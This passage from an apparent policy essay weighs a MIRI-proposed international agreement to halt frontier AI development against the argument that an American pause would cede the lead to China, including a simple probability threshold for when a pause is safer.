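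Scher and colleagues at MIRI took the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of their models. The treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers low, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and North Korea built a bomb after joining. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this record and argue that an AI agreement needs a better one, because they think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

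As of mid-2025, they thought neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to their plan, and they suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust and share information. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspectors might leak secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers over computing. They also find it hard to predict whether the enforcement measures would prevent a secret state project. World leaders might one day have to choose between trusting that no such project existed and abandoning the agreement so they could build superintelligence themselves.

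Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it right away, but they also worried that better AI or new ways to develop AI could make it ineffective. More than a year later, the number of chips to find has more than doubled, and AI does more of the research that the agreement would restrict.

### Whether a pause would hand the lead to China

David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, is one of many who argue that an American pause would let China win. The estimates above give this argument a lot of support. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the frontier might stand still for less than a year before Chinese companies took the lead. Those companies would operate under a government that American voters cannot influence, and might publish the weights of their best models for anyone to use. The dangers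 that led to the pause would return, and Washington would be less able to address them. China would have gained an advantage in hacking and weapons design, and would have less reason to sign a treaty because its main rival had already stopped. Cheating would also be easier to hide in China than in the United States, where journalists, courts and whistleblowers could more easily expose it.

Supporters of a pause answer that the lead is worth having only if the winner can control what it builds, since an uncontrolled American superintelligence would be as deadly as a Chinese one. They can add that a pause need not last until China catches up. The United States could stop for three months, invite China to do the same under inspection, and resume if it refused. This would use up part of the lead but show whether a deal was possible. The United States would also keep some bargaining power, because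 it and its allies could tighten chip exports if China refused and relax them for permitted uses if it agreed. In 1958, before they had any treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each stopped nuclear tests on condition that the other did too, and neither resumed for almost three years.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Let *U* be the chance of disaster if the United States keeps racing, *C* the chance if it pauses and China takes the lead, and *D* the chance if the two countries agree to stop. Disaster here includes both losing control of AI and a government using it to dominate others. If a pause has a probability *d* of producing an agreement, and racing never produces one, a pause is safer when:

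*d* > (*C* − *U*) ÷ (*C* − *D*)

Someone who puts these risks at 20, 25 and 5 per cent should favour a pause if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of leading to a deal. That threshold rises to 80 per cent for someone who thinks American companies are fairly safe and Chinese leadership very dangerous, with figures of 10, 30 and 5 per cent. A short pause that the United States can end before losing its lead brings *C* closer to *U*, so a much lower chance of a deal is enough to justify it than an open-ended pause would require.

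Four facts would do most to settle the argument:

- Whether developers can reliably control systems that are much more capable than people. If they can, the country that leads matters a great deal. If they cannot, it matters much less.
- How fast Chinese companies would advance without new American models and chips. Their progress after a tightening of export controls is some evidence, provided analysts can estimate how many chips smugglers brought in.
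- Whether the Chinese government wants a halt. It proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation in 2025, but that commits it to no limit on training. Accepting foreign inspectors at one large data centre would be much stronger evidence.
- Whether it could enforce a halt at home. The mining ban showed that Beijing can close most of an industry within weeks, and also that thousands of people will go on running forbidden computers in places where the police do not look. AI companies are fewer and bigger than bitcoin miners, which makes them easier to stop, provided the training limit is high enough that small clusters do not matter.
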